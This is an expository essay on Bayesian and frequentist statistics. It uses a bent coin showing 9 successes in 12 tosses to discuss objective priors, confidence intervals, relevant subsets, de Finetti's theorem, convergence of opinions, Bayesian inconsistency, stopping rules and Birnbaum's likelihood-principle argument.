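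Berger's *Rejoinder* (2006) draws the opposite lesson from the same example. Since people differ about extrasensory perception, it is useful to report the Bayes factor and let readers supply their own opinions. This seems right, but the Bayes factor also depends on a prior. If the success rate of someone who is not guessing is given a uniform prior between 0.5 and 1, on the assumption that nobody does reliably worse than chance, the factor doubles to 18.5. Berger concedes that the Bayes factor cannot be completely separated from prior opinion here.

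Goldstein's sharpest objection is to the word "objective". In *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics* (2006), his reply to the discussion, he says that people take an objective conclusion to be one that the evidence would force on any reasonable person. A conclusion based on a formal prior may not meet that standard. Berger had defended the label partly because no other carries as much weight outside statistics. Goldstein compares this to offering a money-back guarantee because customers like guarantees, then refusing refunds. He would call the method "formal Bayes". Goldstein has the stronger argument about the name, and *Inferential Models* (2026) reaches a similar view from outside the debate. It notes that flat and Jeffreys-type priors can lead to noticeably different scientific conclusions, and advises anyone who wants to be a Bayesian to specify a prior that represents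 real information.

Berger admits that formal priors can break the rules of coherence. Let x be one measurement of an unknown quantity θ, with a bell-shaped error of standard deviation 1. With a flat prior, the probability that θ is below x is one half, whatever x turns out to be. An opponent can exploit this by betting at even odds that θ is below x whenever x is positive, and not betting otherwise. If θ is zero or negative, the opponent wins every such bet. If θ is 1, then x is positive 84% of the time and above θ 50% of the time, so the opponent wins about 59% of the bets. The advantage shrinks as θ grows but never disappears. Berger concludes that immunity to such bets is too much to ask of a method for communicating information.

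He also denies that subjective analysis is coherent in practice, because a full prior requires infinitely many exact judgements and an expert supplies only a handful, so the statistician fills in the rest with a convenient curve. Readers also cannot check an elicitation that took days of conversation. Goldstein accepts much of this and allows formal priors for problems that do not merit a full subjective analysis, but he sees no reason to discard knowledge when a problem is important. He doubts, for example, that a regulator would license a new drug because it passed a procedure that ignored evidence about similar drugs, if a careful analysis using that evidence found the drug likely to be dangerous.

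Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, thought that Berger and Goldstein would probably reach similar conclusions from a particular set of data, and wrote nine questions to find out where they differed. The most revealing is whether a careful analysis with a default prior shows roughly what any reasonable person ought to think. Kass would say so only when the data overwhelm every reasonable prior, and is reluctant to report a posterior probability otherwise. Goldstein agrees that no default prior has special status when there is little data. Berger thinks the default answer is still useful because it shows what one can learn assuming minimal prior information, and he would be comfortable with it even after a single observation.

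By Kass's standard, 9 successes in 12 are not enough to report 0.954 without qualification, because a sceptic with an unremarkable prior gets 0.859. Berger could report 0.954 as long as he says which assumption it rests on. The disagreement is smaller than the language of the debate suggests. In *Science, subjectivity and software*, O'Hagan (2006), one of the discussants, called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", though he admitted that the words were deliberately inflammatory. Berger wrote that he was "a complete subjective Bayesian" as far as the philosophy of reasoning goes.

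### When weak priors give strong conclusions

A vague prior, such as a flat one, can produce overconfident conclusions, as Gelman and Yao (2020) show in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*. Suppose an experiment estimates the effect of a treatment, and the estimate is exactly one standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate) above zero. Most researchers would consider this barely distinguishable from noise. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the effect is positive is 84%, and a person who believed that should be willing to bet on it at 5 to 1. Gelman and Yao think that anyone who made such bets regularly would lose money. An estimate two standard errors above zero gives a probability of about 98%, which they also consider much too high.

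The flat prior causes this trouble because it makes an effect of a thousand standard errors as plausible as an effect of one. Researchers usually design studies just large enough to detect the effect they hope for, so real effects tend to be about as large as the standard error, or smaller. Gelman and Yao suggest a bell-shaped prior centred on zero whose standard deviation equals the standard error. This lowers the 84% to 76% and the 98% to 92%. A very wide bell curve would give almost the same results as the flat prior.

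They acknowledge that their argument has a frequentist element. The claim that the bets would lose money assumes a population of experiments that the flat prior misdescribes. A strict subjectivist could answer that the 84% was never meant to match a frequency, but someone who chose the flat prior as a default could not, because they never held it as an opinion.

Bayes factors are even more sensitive to the prior. In one of Gelman and Yao's examples, a statistician compares a model that includes a variable's effect with one that omits it. Widening the prior on that effect from a standard deviation of 10 to 1,000 hardly changes the estimate of the effect but changes the Bayes factor about a hundredfold.

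Gelman and Yao also reject the view that a prior is beyond criticism because it records someone's belief. They argue that if people could reliably write down their beliefs as a distribution, they could look at the data and write down the posterior without Bayes' theorem. Since people can't do this, Gelman and Yao see no reason to trust the prior completely. This argument is a little quick, because it may be easier to have sound opinions about coins in general than to judge how 9 heads in 12 tosses should change them. Their practical advice still holds, though. They treat the prior as an assumption, and take an absurd posterior as a sign that the statistician knew something relevant and left it out.

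### Are likelihoods any less arbitrary?

The most common complaint against Bayesian methods is that the answer depends on a prior that somebody chose, to which Bayesians usually reply that somebody chose the likelihood too. Goldstein holds that every part of the specification encodes subjective judgements, in both the likelihood and the prior. Fienberg (2006), in *Does it Make Sense to be an "Objective Bayesian"?*, adds that the likelihood and the prior are hard to separate. Berger agrees that model choices typically affect the answer much more than choices of prior do, but says he leaves model choices out of the debate because statisticians have traditionally done so.

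In the bent coin example, the likelihood θ⁹(1−θ)³ assumes that no toss affects another. If whoever tosses the coin tends to repeat the previous throw, the 12 tosses might give only about as much information as 6 independent ones, and we can roughly allow for this by halving both exponents. With a uniform prior, the probability that θ exceeds 0.5 then falls from 0.954 to 0.872, almost as far as it fell when the sceptical prior replaced the uniform one. An analyst who uses no prior but assumes independence has therefore made a choice that matters about as much as the sceptic's choice of prior.

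This reply works against anyone who thinks frequentist methods involve no judgement, but it does not show that the two kinds of judgement are equally easy to correct. The assumption that tosses are independent can be checked, because a few hundred tosses would show whether heads tend to follow heads. A prior for one coin concerns a single value of θ, so the data can discredit the prior only if they fall far outside what it predicted. Under the sceptical prior, 9 or more successes in 12 had a probability of 12.6%, and under the uniform prior 31%, so the result discredits neither. When there are many coins, as in the factory, their results test the prior as they test any other part of the model, and it becomes hard to say whether the distribution of θ among the coins is a prior or part of the likelihood.

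Some people would drop the contrast altogether. Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, uses a football team's scoring rate to argue that model and data belong to one system of beliefs, which must be coherent and also answer to other people and a shared world. Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, a comment on Berger and Goldstein, holds that all Bayesian work is subjective and that both coherence and good long-run agreement with the facts should guide it. Both want priors that other people can examine, which seems a reasonable thing to ask of likelihoods too. The frequentist's remaining advantage is narrower than the complaint suggests. For a single constant with no population behind it, more data from the same experiment can show that the likelihood is wrong, but mostly cannot show that the prior is.

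## What does repeating an experiment tell each side?

After 9 successes in 12 tosses, a frequentist's exact 95% confidence interval for the coin's success rate θ runs from 0.43 to 0.95. A Bayesian's 95% credible interval, from a uniform prior, runs from 0.46 to 0.91. The "95%" means something different in each, so the two intervals answer different questions.

The confidence interval contains every value of θ for which 9 heads would not be an extreme result. It runs from 0.43, where 12 tosses would give 9 or more heads only 2.5% of the time, to 0.945, where they would give 9 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Every other possible count, from 0 to 12 heads, has an interval constructed the same way. Whatever the true θ is, the interval misses it only when the count falls in one of two tails, each with a probability of at most 2.5%. So in repeated sets of 12 tosses, at least 95% of the intervals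 contain θ. The share that do is the procedure's coverage.

Jerzy Neyman set out the theory of these intervals in 1937. In his account θ is a constant, and the ends of the interval vary with the tosses. Once the data are in and the limits are known to be, say, 1 and 2, Neyman denied that θ has a 95% probability of lying between them, since it either does or does not. But a statistician who always follows the recipe can rely on being right about 95% of the time in the long run, even if they estimate a coin's bias one day and a river's flow the next.

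Neyman regarded this as a policy for action. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977), he called it inductive behaviour to distinguish it from the inductive reasoning of his rival R. A. Fisher. He was amused by exchanges in which an authority on subjectivist statistics told a practising statistician that confidence intervals were discredited, and the statistician replied that they met the needs of applied work exactly.

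The Bayesian concludes that, given the uniform prior, the model and these 12 tosses, there is a 95% probability that this coin's θ lies between 0.46 and 0.91. This claim does not refer to any other set of 12 tosses.

Each side can also judge the other's interval by its own standard. With the uniform prior, the confidence interval has a posterior probability of 98%, so a Bayesian would call it too wide. The credible interval's coverage depends on the coin. It contains the true value in 96% of repetitions if θ is 0.5, in 91% if θ is 0.75, and in none if θ is 0.999, because even 12 heads out of 12 give an interval that stops at 0.998. Averaged over θ, with the uniform prior as weights, the coverage is exactly 95%. A Bayesian whose prior is right about a population of coins therefore gets 95% coverage on average over that population, whereas Neyman wanted a guarantee for each coin separately.

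### A scale that is wrong by one gram

In the 1980s, Berger and the statistician Robert Wolpert used an example to show how much a procedure's long-run success rate can differ from what the data show in a particular case. Suppose each reading from a faulty scale is one gram too heavy or one gram too light, with equal probability, and someone weighs an object twice. If the true weight is θ, each reading is θ − 1 or θ + 1.

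If the readings are 9 and 11, θ must be 10. If both are 11, θ is either 10 or 12, and both values give these readings the same probability. A reasonable procedure is to report the midpoint when the readings differ and one gram less than the reading when they agree. The report is always right when the readings differ and right half the time when they agree. Each case occurs half the time, so the procedure is right 75% of the time, whatever θ is, and no procedure can guarantee a higher rate for every θ.

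But anyone who has seen two readings of 11 knows that 75% is the wrong figure for this case. A Bayesian who thought 10 and 12 equally probable beforehand still gives each a probability of one half, and one who has handled the object and thinks it is probably light can favour 10. If Ann is always willing to pay 75p for a ticket that pays £1 if the procedure's report is right, an opponent can choose to sell her tickets only when the readings agree, and she will lose an average of 25p on each.

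Statisticians call the pairs of readings that agree a relevant subset. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) defines this, following Robert Buehler, as a fixed set of possible data that can be recognised once the data are in, and within which the intervals contain the true value less often than their stated rate by some definite margin, whatever the true value is. Here the margin is 25 percentage points.

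A frequentist can answer that the 75% came from counting the wrong repetitions. Whether the readings agree depends only on the scale's errors, so it carries no information about θ by itself. Statisticians call such a feature of the data ancillary. The frequentist can group the repetitions by whether the readings agree and report 100% coverage for pairs that differ and 50% for pairs that agree, both of which are still long-run frequencies. In this example, that removes the disagreement with a Bayesian who has no prior preference between 10 and 12. It also requires the frequentist to choose a reference class, as an insurer does for a fifty-year-old man.

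In other problems the choice has a drawback. In an example by B. L. Welch, which the physicist Robert Cousins discusses in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), two observations fall at random within half a unit of an unknown μ. If they are 0.9 apart, μ must lie within 0.05 of their midpoint. If they nearly coincide, μ could be almost half a unit from the midpoint. An interval of the midpoint plus or minus 0.217 covers μ in 68% of all repetitions, but it always covers μ when the observations are more than 0.57 apart and does so only 43% of the time when they coincide.

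Conditioning on the distance between the observations gives an interval that is narrow for widely spaced pairs and wide for close ones, and that covers μ 68% of the time at every distance. But its average width is 0.453, compared with 0.434 for the fixed interval. Cousins points out that, over all repetitions, some tests have more power than those behind the conditional interval, meaning a better chance of rejecting a wrong value of μ. A frequentist who cares only about the long-run record therefore has a reason not to condition, even though some of the resulting intervals are plainly too wide or too narrow for the data in hand.

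There can also be more than one feature to condition on, and *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (2021) describes a case where two ancillary features give different conditional coverage. An opponent can't exploit either choice with the kind of betting that ruined Ann, because after conditioning on one feature, the other reveals no bias that runs in the same direction for every θ. So the betting argument doesn't settle which of the two coverage values the frequentist should use.

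### A signal that cannot be negative

Physicists argued over a similar problem in 2025. An experiment looking for rare particles counts n events, some from background and the rest from the signal. The expected number of background events, b, is known. The expected number of signal events, θ, is unknown but cannot be negative. The count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, with mean θ + b.

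Suppose the background b is 5 and the detector records nothing. A standard 95% confidence interval for the mean then runs from 0 to 3.69. Subtracting the background gives an interval for θ from −5 to −1.31, which contains only impossible values. The procedure still has its guaranteed coverage, because the guarantee allows some intervals to miss θ, but anyone can see that this one has missed.

The physicist Frank Porter still recommends such intervals in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025). He holds that frequentist statistics describe a measurement, while a statement about the true value of θ needs degrees of belief, which he leaves to Bayesian methods. On this view, a negative interval accurately describes an unusually low count, and replacing it with zero would discard information.

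In *Comment on Frank Porter, "Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution"* (2025), Cousins objected that neither the model nor the likelihood exists for negative θ. He thought readers would in practice cut Porter's intervals off at zero, which would sometimes leave an empty interval. The intervals he and Gary Feldman had devised in 1998 respect this limit and are never empty. He also defended the phrase "frequentist inference", which Porter wanted to avoid, as long-established usage. In *Response to Comment from Robert Cousins* (2025), Porter admitted that his position might be more extreme than much historical precedent, but thought that it kept description separate from belief.

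Porter's position is consistent, and close to Neyman's refusal to attach 95% to a particular interval. It is less clear what a reader should do with the description. Porter infers from an estimate of −2 ± 1 that θ is "probably" not much above zero, and says that this "probably" is vague until a Bayesian makes it precise. A Bayesian can do that here with a uniform prior on θ ≥ 0. When no events are observed, the likelihood is proportional to e^(−θ), so θ is below 3.0 with probability 95%, whatever the background was. That answer needs a prior, and Porter wants something else because two people may not share one.

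The trouble also affects intervals that are not obviously wrong. Suppose a quantity μ cannot be negative, and an instrument measures it with a bell-shaped error of standard deviation 1. The usual 95% upper limit is the reading plus 1.64. *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (2011) shows that among negative readings the limit is correct at most 90% of the time. The rate is 90% if μ is 0 and falls to 68% if μ is 1. So a physicist who gets a negative reading should trust the limit less than its 95% label suggests, even when the limit is positive.

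### Tosses in any order

Repetition poses a different problem for subjectivists. Statisticians describe the 12 tosses as independent trials with an unknown chance θ, but de Finetti thought that no such chance existed. And if the tosses were independent under Ann's own probabilities, she could not learn from them, because her probability for heads on the next toss would be the same after nine heads in twelve as before the first toss.

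De Finetti replaced independence with exchangeability. A person regards a sequence of tosses as exchangeable if the probability they give it does not depend on the order of the outcomes. All 220 orders of 9 heads and 3 tails then have equal probability, but the person can still treat the result of one toss as evidence about another.

Ann, for example, gives equal weight to a 0.75 and a 0.25 chance of heads. Her probability for heads then tails is 0.1875, the same as for tails then heads, so the order does not matter to her. Her probability for two heads in a row is (0.75² + 0.25²)/2, or 0.3125, which is more than the 0.25 she would give if she treated the tosses as independent. After she sees one head, her probability for another rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

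Ann started from chances. De Finetti's representation theorem, which he proved in 1931, shows that she could have started from exchangeability instead. If a person judges an endless sequence of heads and tails to be exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for any N tosses with s heads in a particular order,

P(x₁, …, x_N) = ∫ θ^s (1−θ)^(N−s) dμ(θ).

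The expression under the integral is the usual likelihood for independent tosses, and μ acts as the prior. So someone who never mentions chance, and judges only that the order of the tosses doesn't matter, assigns the same probabilities as someone who believes the tosses are independent with an unknown θ.

*An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (Kirsch 2018) shows where μ comes from. The kth power of the relative frequency of heads in N tosses is an average over all ways of picking k tosses, with repeats allowed. When N is large, almost all of those picks are k different tosses. By exchangeability, any k different tosses have the same probability of all landing heads as the first k. So as N grows, the expected value of the kth power of the frequency approaches the person's probability that the first k tosses all land heads. The limits for all values of k together determine the distribution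 μ. It describes the person's opinion about the frequency of heads in a very long run, and a subjectivist can understand "θ is probably above one half" as an opinion about that frequency.

The theorem also yields a forecast for the next toss. Divide the probability of the observed tosses followed by a head by the probability of the observed tosses alone. With a uniform μ and s heads in n tosses, this is

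∫ θ^(s+1)(1−θ)^(n−s) dθ / ∫ θ^s(1−θ)^(n−s) dθ.

For whole numbers a and b, the integral of θ^a(1−θ)^b from 0 to 1 is a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. Substituting and cancelling leaves

P(next toss is heads) = (s + 1)/(n + 2),

which is 10/14, or 0.714, for the bent coin. It is the general form of Laplace's rule of succession.

The same number follows without mentioning θ. A uniform μ amounts to judging every number of heads equally probable, so in 12 tosses each count from 0 to 12 has probability 1/13. The 220 orders with 9 heads are equally probable, so each has probability 1/2,860. In 13 tosses each count has probability 1/14, so each of the 286 orders with 10 heads has probability 1/4,004. Dividing 1/4,004 by 1/2,860 gives 10/14.

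De Finetti's result requires an infinite sequence, the same idealisation that critics objected to in limiting frequentism. It can fail for short sequences. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) gives the case of two outcomes that are certain to differ, with heads first or tails first equally probable. Drawing both balls from a bag that holds one white and one black has the same structure. The order doesn't affect the probability, but no mixture of independent tosses can reproduce this case, because every such mixture gives two matching results a probability of at least one half.

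The failure shrinks as the sequence gets longer. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes a 1980 result by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman. If k exchangeable tosses could be the start of n exchangeable tosses, some mixture of independent trials matches the probabilities of the k tosses to within 4k/n. For 12 tosses that could be extended to 4,800, the error is at most 0.01. A subjectivist therefore only has to assume that the exchangeable sequence could be extended to a few thousand tosses.

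Exchangeability is a judgement, and it can be wrong. Someone who suspects that the coin changed during the experiment has reason not to judge the tosses exchangeable. A frequentist may ask why anyone would think the order of the tosses doesn't matter unless they already believed that each toss had the same chance of heads. That is probably how most people reach the judgement. The theorem shows that a subjectivist can do the statistics without chances, but it doesn't rule out that chances exist.

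### How people come to agree

People with different priors often come to agree as data accumulate, and Bayesians have long relied on this to answer the complaint that their probabilities are personal. The uniform-prior analyst and the sceptic with the Beta(10, 10) prior were far apart after 12 tosses, but if heads keep coming up three times in four, their forecasts after 1,200 tosses are 0.750 and 0.746.

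David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this in 1962. Suppose Ann and Ben watch the same endless sequence and both conditionalise on what they see, and every event to which Ann gives a positive probability also has a positive probability for Ben. Then Ann is certain, in the sense of probability 1, that their probabilities will merge, meaning that the largest difference between them over all events in the remaining sequence, however complicated, will shrink to zero. If the condition also holds the other way round, both are certain of this, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains. The uniform-prior analyst and the sceptic meet the condition in both directions.

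The Blackwell–Dubins condition covers events that involve the whole infinite sequence, and it is easier to violate than it looks. Suppose Ann still considers only two possible chances of heads, 0.25 and 0.75, while Ben has a uniform prior. If heads come up 75% of the time, both will soon give heads on the next toss a probability close to 0.75. But their opinions about the infinite sequence will not merge. Ann will be nearly certain that the long-run frequency is exactly 0.75, while Ben will always give that a probability of 0, because a uniform distribution gives no weight to any single point. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary for merging in Blackwell and Dubins's strong sense.

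*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on the Bayesian reading, the theorem shows that one forecaster believes the two sets of forecasts will converge. Ann is certain that Ben's forecasts for the next toss will converge to hers, since his prior is open to both of her values, but Ben is certain that hers will not converge to his. If the coin's rate is really 0.6, her posterior will settle on 0.75, the closer of her two candidates, and she will overstate the probability of heads for as long as she keeps tossing. Merging also assumes that people have the same evidence, and two people who merge may both be wrong.

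The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends the agreement to frequentists, assuming that the data come from the model with some true value of θ. It is named after the Russian mathematician Sergei Bernstein and the same von Mises who denied that a single toss has a probability, and its earliest versions go back to Laplace in 1774. For the coin, the posterior after a large number n of tosses is close to a bell curve centred on the observed proportion p, with variance p(1 − p)/n, whatever the prior was. Frequentists get nearly the same curve when they work out how the observed proportion varies between repetitions. A 95% credible interval is therefore also an approximate 95% confidence interval.

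After 900 heads in 1,200 tosses, the exact confidence interval and the credible intervals of the uniform-prior analyst and the sceptic all run from 0.72 to 0.77. After 9 in 12, the bell curve gives an interval from 0.51 to 0.995, which matches neither of the intervals at the start well, so 12 tosses are too few for the theorem to be much use.

The theorem also has several conditions:

- The model must have a fixed, finite number of parameters, and the probabilities it gives must vary smoothly with them.
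- Different values of the parameters must give different probabilities for the data, so that the data can tell them apart.
- The prior must have a positive, continuous density around the true value.
- The true value must not lie on the edge of its range, as the physicists' θ does if there is no signal at all.
- The model must be correct.

When the model is wrong, more data may not help. If the tosser's habit of repeating throws halves the information in the data, both schools' intervals will be too narrow by a factor of about 1.4. More tosses will still bring the frequentist and Bayesian intervals closer together, but a 95% interval of either kind will contain θ only about 83% of the time, no matter how many tosses there are.

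### When more data do not help

Even with a correct model and a prior that excludes nothing, a Bayesian can converge on the wrong answer. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, studied when this happens. They called a prior consistent at a parameter value if, when that value is true, the posterior almost certainly gathers around it as data accumulate.

For coins and dice, a prior is consistent at θ as long as it gives a positive probability to every interval around θ, however small. The uniform prior and the sceptic's prior meet this condition for every coin, but Ann's meets it only for 0.25 and 0.75. Consistency is harder to guarantee when there are infinitely many possible outcomes and the unknown is a whole probability distribution rather than a number or two. Methods for such problems are called nonparametric.

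Their usual prior is the Dirichlet process. It starts from a best guess H at the unknown distribution and a number α that measures confidence in that guess. Under this prior, after i observations, the next is a fresh draw from H with probability α/(α + i) and otherwise exactly repeats an earlier one, so repeated values are to be expected.

Suppose a statistician thinks that H may be exactly right, and puts half the prior probability on H itself and half on a Dirichlet process around it with α = 1. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) credits this case to Thomas Ferguson and colleagues in 1992. The data are precise measurements from some other continuous distribution, so no two are equal. If H is exactly right, we would expect no repeats. Under the Dirichlet process, the probability that ten observations are all fresh draws is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/10, or about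 one in 3.6 million. Fresh draws come from H under both halves of the prior, so nothing else in the data favors one half over the other. After ten observations, the odds are therefore about 3.6 million to one that H is exactly right, however badly it fits, and they keep rising as more data arrive.

The statistician's approach in this example was not unusual, since Jeffreys himself tested precise hypotheses by giving them half the prior probability. The 2026 paper proves a more general result for a statistician who puts no upper limit on α, and argues against the view that such failures arise only in contrived cases. Freedman and Diaconis had shown that an upper limit on α restores consistency, but a statistician unaware of the problem would have no reason to impose one.

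Diaconis and Freedman's main example is the everyday task of finding the centre, θ, of a set of measurements. Each measurement is θ plus an error, and the errors have an unknown distribution that is symmetric around zero. They gave θ a bell-shaped prior. For the error distribution, they used a symmetrised Dirichlet process prior based on the Cauchy curve, which looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails. Other statisticians had proposed priors of this kind for practical use.

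When no two measurements are equal, this prior can lead to nearly the same estimate as assuming that the errors follow the Cauchy curve. The likelihood is then the product of 1/(1 + (x − θ)²) over all measurements x. Suppose the true centre is 0 and the measurements lie close to −2 and +2 in about equal numbers. Each pair of measurements, one from either side, contributes a factor of 1/25 at θ = 0 but 1/16 at θ = 1.73 and at θ = −1.73. After 100 measurements, 50 on each side, the likelihood at those two wrong values is about five billion times its value at the truth. Each surplus measurement on one side multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong value on that side over the other by about 14. As the balance between the sides shifts, the estimate keeps swinging between the two wrong values.

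Diaconis and Freedman smoothed this two-point case into a continuous error distribution with its highest peak at 0 and lower peaks on either side. The estimate still ends up near one of two wrong values, each with probability about one half. The average and the median of the measurements both converge on the true centre.

Joseph Doob proved in 1948 that, under general conditions, a person's prior gives probability 1 to the set of parameter values at which that prior is consistent. A Bayesian is therefore certain beforehand that their own posterior will converge on the truth, because any failures are confined to a set of values with prior probability zero. Diaconis and Freedman agree that anyone who really holds a sharp prior opinion should use it and ignore such failures. But few people have a detailed opinion about an entire unknown distribution, and people usually choose the details of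 the prior for mathematical convenience. *The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem for models with symmetric error* (2015) makes a related point, that a set of failures with prior probability zero may still matter when the parameter has infinitely many dimensions.

In 1963 Freedman built a prior for an unknown distribution on the whole numbers. It gave weight to an infinite list of distributions that came ever closer to the truth, but the weights fell so fast that the posterior concentrated around a wrong distribution instead. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) records the objection that nobody could construct this prior without already knowing the truth. Freedman replied in 1965 with a theorem that, in a topological sense, most combinations of prior and true distribution are inconsistent. The theorem's importance is harder to judge, since nobody picks a prior by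 sampling from the space of all priors.

Andrew Barron answered the measurement example differently. In the published discussion of Diaconis and Freedman's paper, he argued that the Dirichlet process was a poor choice of prior there, because it makes the data far less probable than a model of independent draws from any one candidate distribution does. This is a fair criticism, but Barron was judging the prior by how it performs, which strict subjectivists had not usually done.

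A more drastic remedy is to change the updating rule. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) replaces Bayes' theorem with a rule that bounds the penalty for moving away from the prior, and obtains convergence in the measurement problem for any prior. Anyone who adopts this rule gives up conditionalisation, so the arguments from betting no longer support the result.

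When Diaconis and Freedman wrote their 1986 paper, they disagreed about what probability is. Diaconis was a subjectivist, and Freedman had once believed in true parameters with priors over them. They agreed that in problems with many parameters "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have", and that the effect would also appear in large finite samples. They also found a use for imaginary repetitions that a subjectivist can accept. Before adopting a prior, a statistician can invent data sets, compute the posterior for each, and ask whether they would believe it. A statistician who did this with measurements clustered on either side of zero would see the estimate jump between two wrong centres, and would have good reason to choose a different prior before collecting any real data.

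## Does it matter when the experimenter planned to stop?

Suppose the bent coin gave its 9 successes and 3 failures in an order ending with a failure. The experimenter may have planned to toss the coin 12 times, or to keep tossing until the third failure, which happened to come on the twelfth toss. The data are the same either way, but a standard frequentist test gives a different answer for each plan.

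The null hypothesis, the one the test tries to discredit, is that the coin is fair, so θ = 0.5. The one-sided p-value is the probability that a fair coin would do at least as well as this one did. Under the 12-toss plan, that means 9, 10, 11 or 12 successes. A fair coin makes all 4,096 sequences of 12 tosses equally probable, and 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 of them have nine or more successes, so

p = 299/4096 ≈ 0.073.

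Under the three-failure plan the number of successes has no upper limit. But the coin gets nine or more successes before its third failure exactly when the first 11 tosses contain at most two failures. Of the 2,048 sequences of 11 tosses, 1 has no failures, 11 have one and 55 have two, so

p = 67/2048 ≈ 0.033.

A test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. It therefore rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair if the experimenter planned to stop at the third failure, but not if she planned to toss it 12 times. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 0.95 under the 12-toss plan and starts at 0.48 under the three-failure plan. Frequentists accept this because a p-value is a long-run frequency, and the plan determines what counts as a repetition.

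### The likelihood principle

The observed result has probability 55 θ⁹(1−θ)³ under the three-failure plan, because the last toss must be a failure and the other two failures can occur anywhere among the first 11. Its probability under the 12-toss plan is 220 θ⁹(1−θ)³, which is four times as large at every value of θ. The factor of four cancels in Bayes' theorem, so the same prior leads to the same posterior under both plans. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that θ exceeds 0.5 is 0.954 under both. If the prior instead puts probability 0.5 on an exactly fair coin and spreads the rest evenly over θ from 0 to 1, the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 0.41 under both.

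The likelihood principle generalises this. If the results of two experiments on the same parameter have proportional likelihoods, they are equivalent as evidence about it. P-values violate the principle because they include the probabilities of results that did not occur.

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces the special case for stopping plans to the British statistician George Barnard in the 1940s. Savage first heard the idea from Barnard in 1952 and thought it "patently wrong", as he recalled in a remark reproduced in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, but ten years later he found it "patently right". He wrote with Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman that it "restores a simplicity and freedom to experimental design", a line quoted in *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals*.

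The cancellation works whenever the decision to stop depends only on the data so far, or on factors unrelated to θ, such as the budget. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) calls such stopping rules non-informative. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out that even "collect data until they favour my hypothesis" is a rule of this kind.

Some reasons for stopping do carry information. Edwards, Lindman and Savage imagined a man who wants to know how often lions drink at a pool, but is chased away by lions. He should take into account why he left. Simon Kristensen and Erik Parner, in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, describe an experimenter who completes a study and then discards everything after the point where the average was highest. The cutoff depends on data the reader never sees, so the reader cannot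 treat the remaining data as if the study had ended there.

### Birnbaum's theorem

In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum made it harder for frequentists to reject the likelihood principle by deriving the principle from two others that many of them accept.

According to the sufficiency principle, two results of the same experiment are equivalent as evidence if they have the same sufficient summary. A summary of the data is sufficient if, once we know it, the remaining details have the same probabilities whatever θ is. The number of successes in 12 tosses is sufficient under the usual model, because every order with that number is equally probable.

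The conditionality principle concerns experiments chosen at random. In an example David Cox published in 1958, a coin flip decides which of two instruments to use, one far more precise than the other. Someone who knows she used the imprecise instrument should judge the reading by that instrument's accuracy, not by an average over both. In Birnbaum's version, a result from the randomised experiment is equivalent, as evidence, to the same result from the experiment actually performed.

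Suppose the experimenter draws a card. If it is red, she will toss the coin 12 times, and if it is black, she will wait for the third failure. The results "red, 9 and 3" and "black, 9 and 3" have probabilities 110 θ⁹(1−θ)³ and 27.5 θ⁹(1−θ)³. Given that one of them occurred, the card was red with probability 80%, whatever θ is. So a summary that omits the colour in these two cases, and reports every other result in full, is sufficient. By the sufficiency principle, the two results are equivalent. By the conditionality principle, "red, 9 and 3" is equivalent to 9 and 3 under the 12-toss plan, and "black, 9 and 3" is equivalent to 9 and 3 under the three-failure plan. So 9 and 3 under one plan must be equivalent to 9 and 3 under the other, even if nobody draws a card. The same construction works for any two results with proportional likelihoods.

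The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, objects that the derivation requires analyzing the same result in two incompatible ways. Using the sufficient summary in the card experiment means averaging over the card, which gives both results a p-value of 0.053. Conditionality rules out averaging and requires a p-value of 0.073 or 0.033, depending on the card. Mayo concludes that the derivation works only if "the inference from the card experiment" changes meaning halfway through, and that a frequentist can accept both principles and still reject the likelihood principle.

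*Statistical Science*, which published Mayo's paper, also published six discussions of it. Dawid (2014) held that Birnbaum's conditionality principle asserts an equivalence, and that Mayo had interpreted it differently. Mayo insisted in her rejoinder that the definition was the same. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, think the difference lies in the sufficiency principle, which Mayo applies to the output of a method, such as the averaged p-value, while Birnbaum applied it to the conclusion a person draws. A frequentist who reports 0.073 after a red card and 0.033 after a black one draws different conclusions from results with the same sufficient summary, and so violates the principle as Birnbaum meant it.

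Peña and Berger are right about the logic. In *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026) have since used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to prove a version of the theorem for models with finitely many outcomes and parameter values. They show that conditionality alone is enough if it covers every ancillary feature of the data, such as whether the faulty scale's two readings agree. Applying conditionality four times in a chain then connects any two results with proportional likelihoods.

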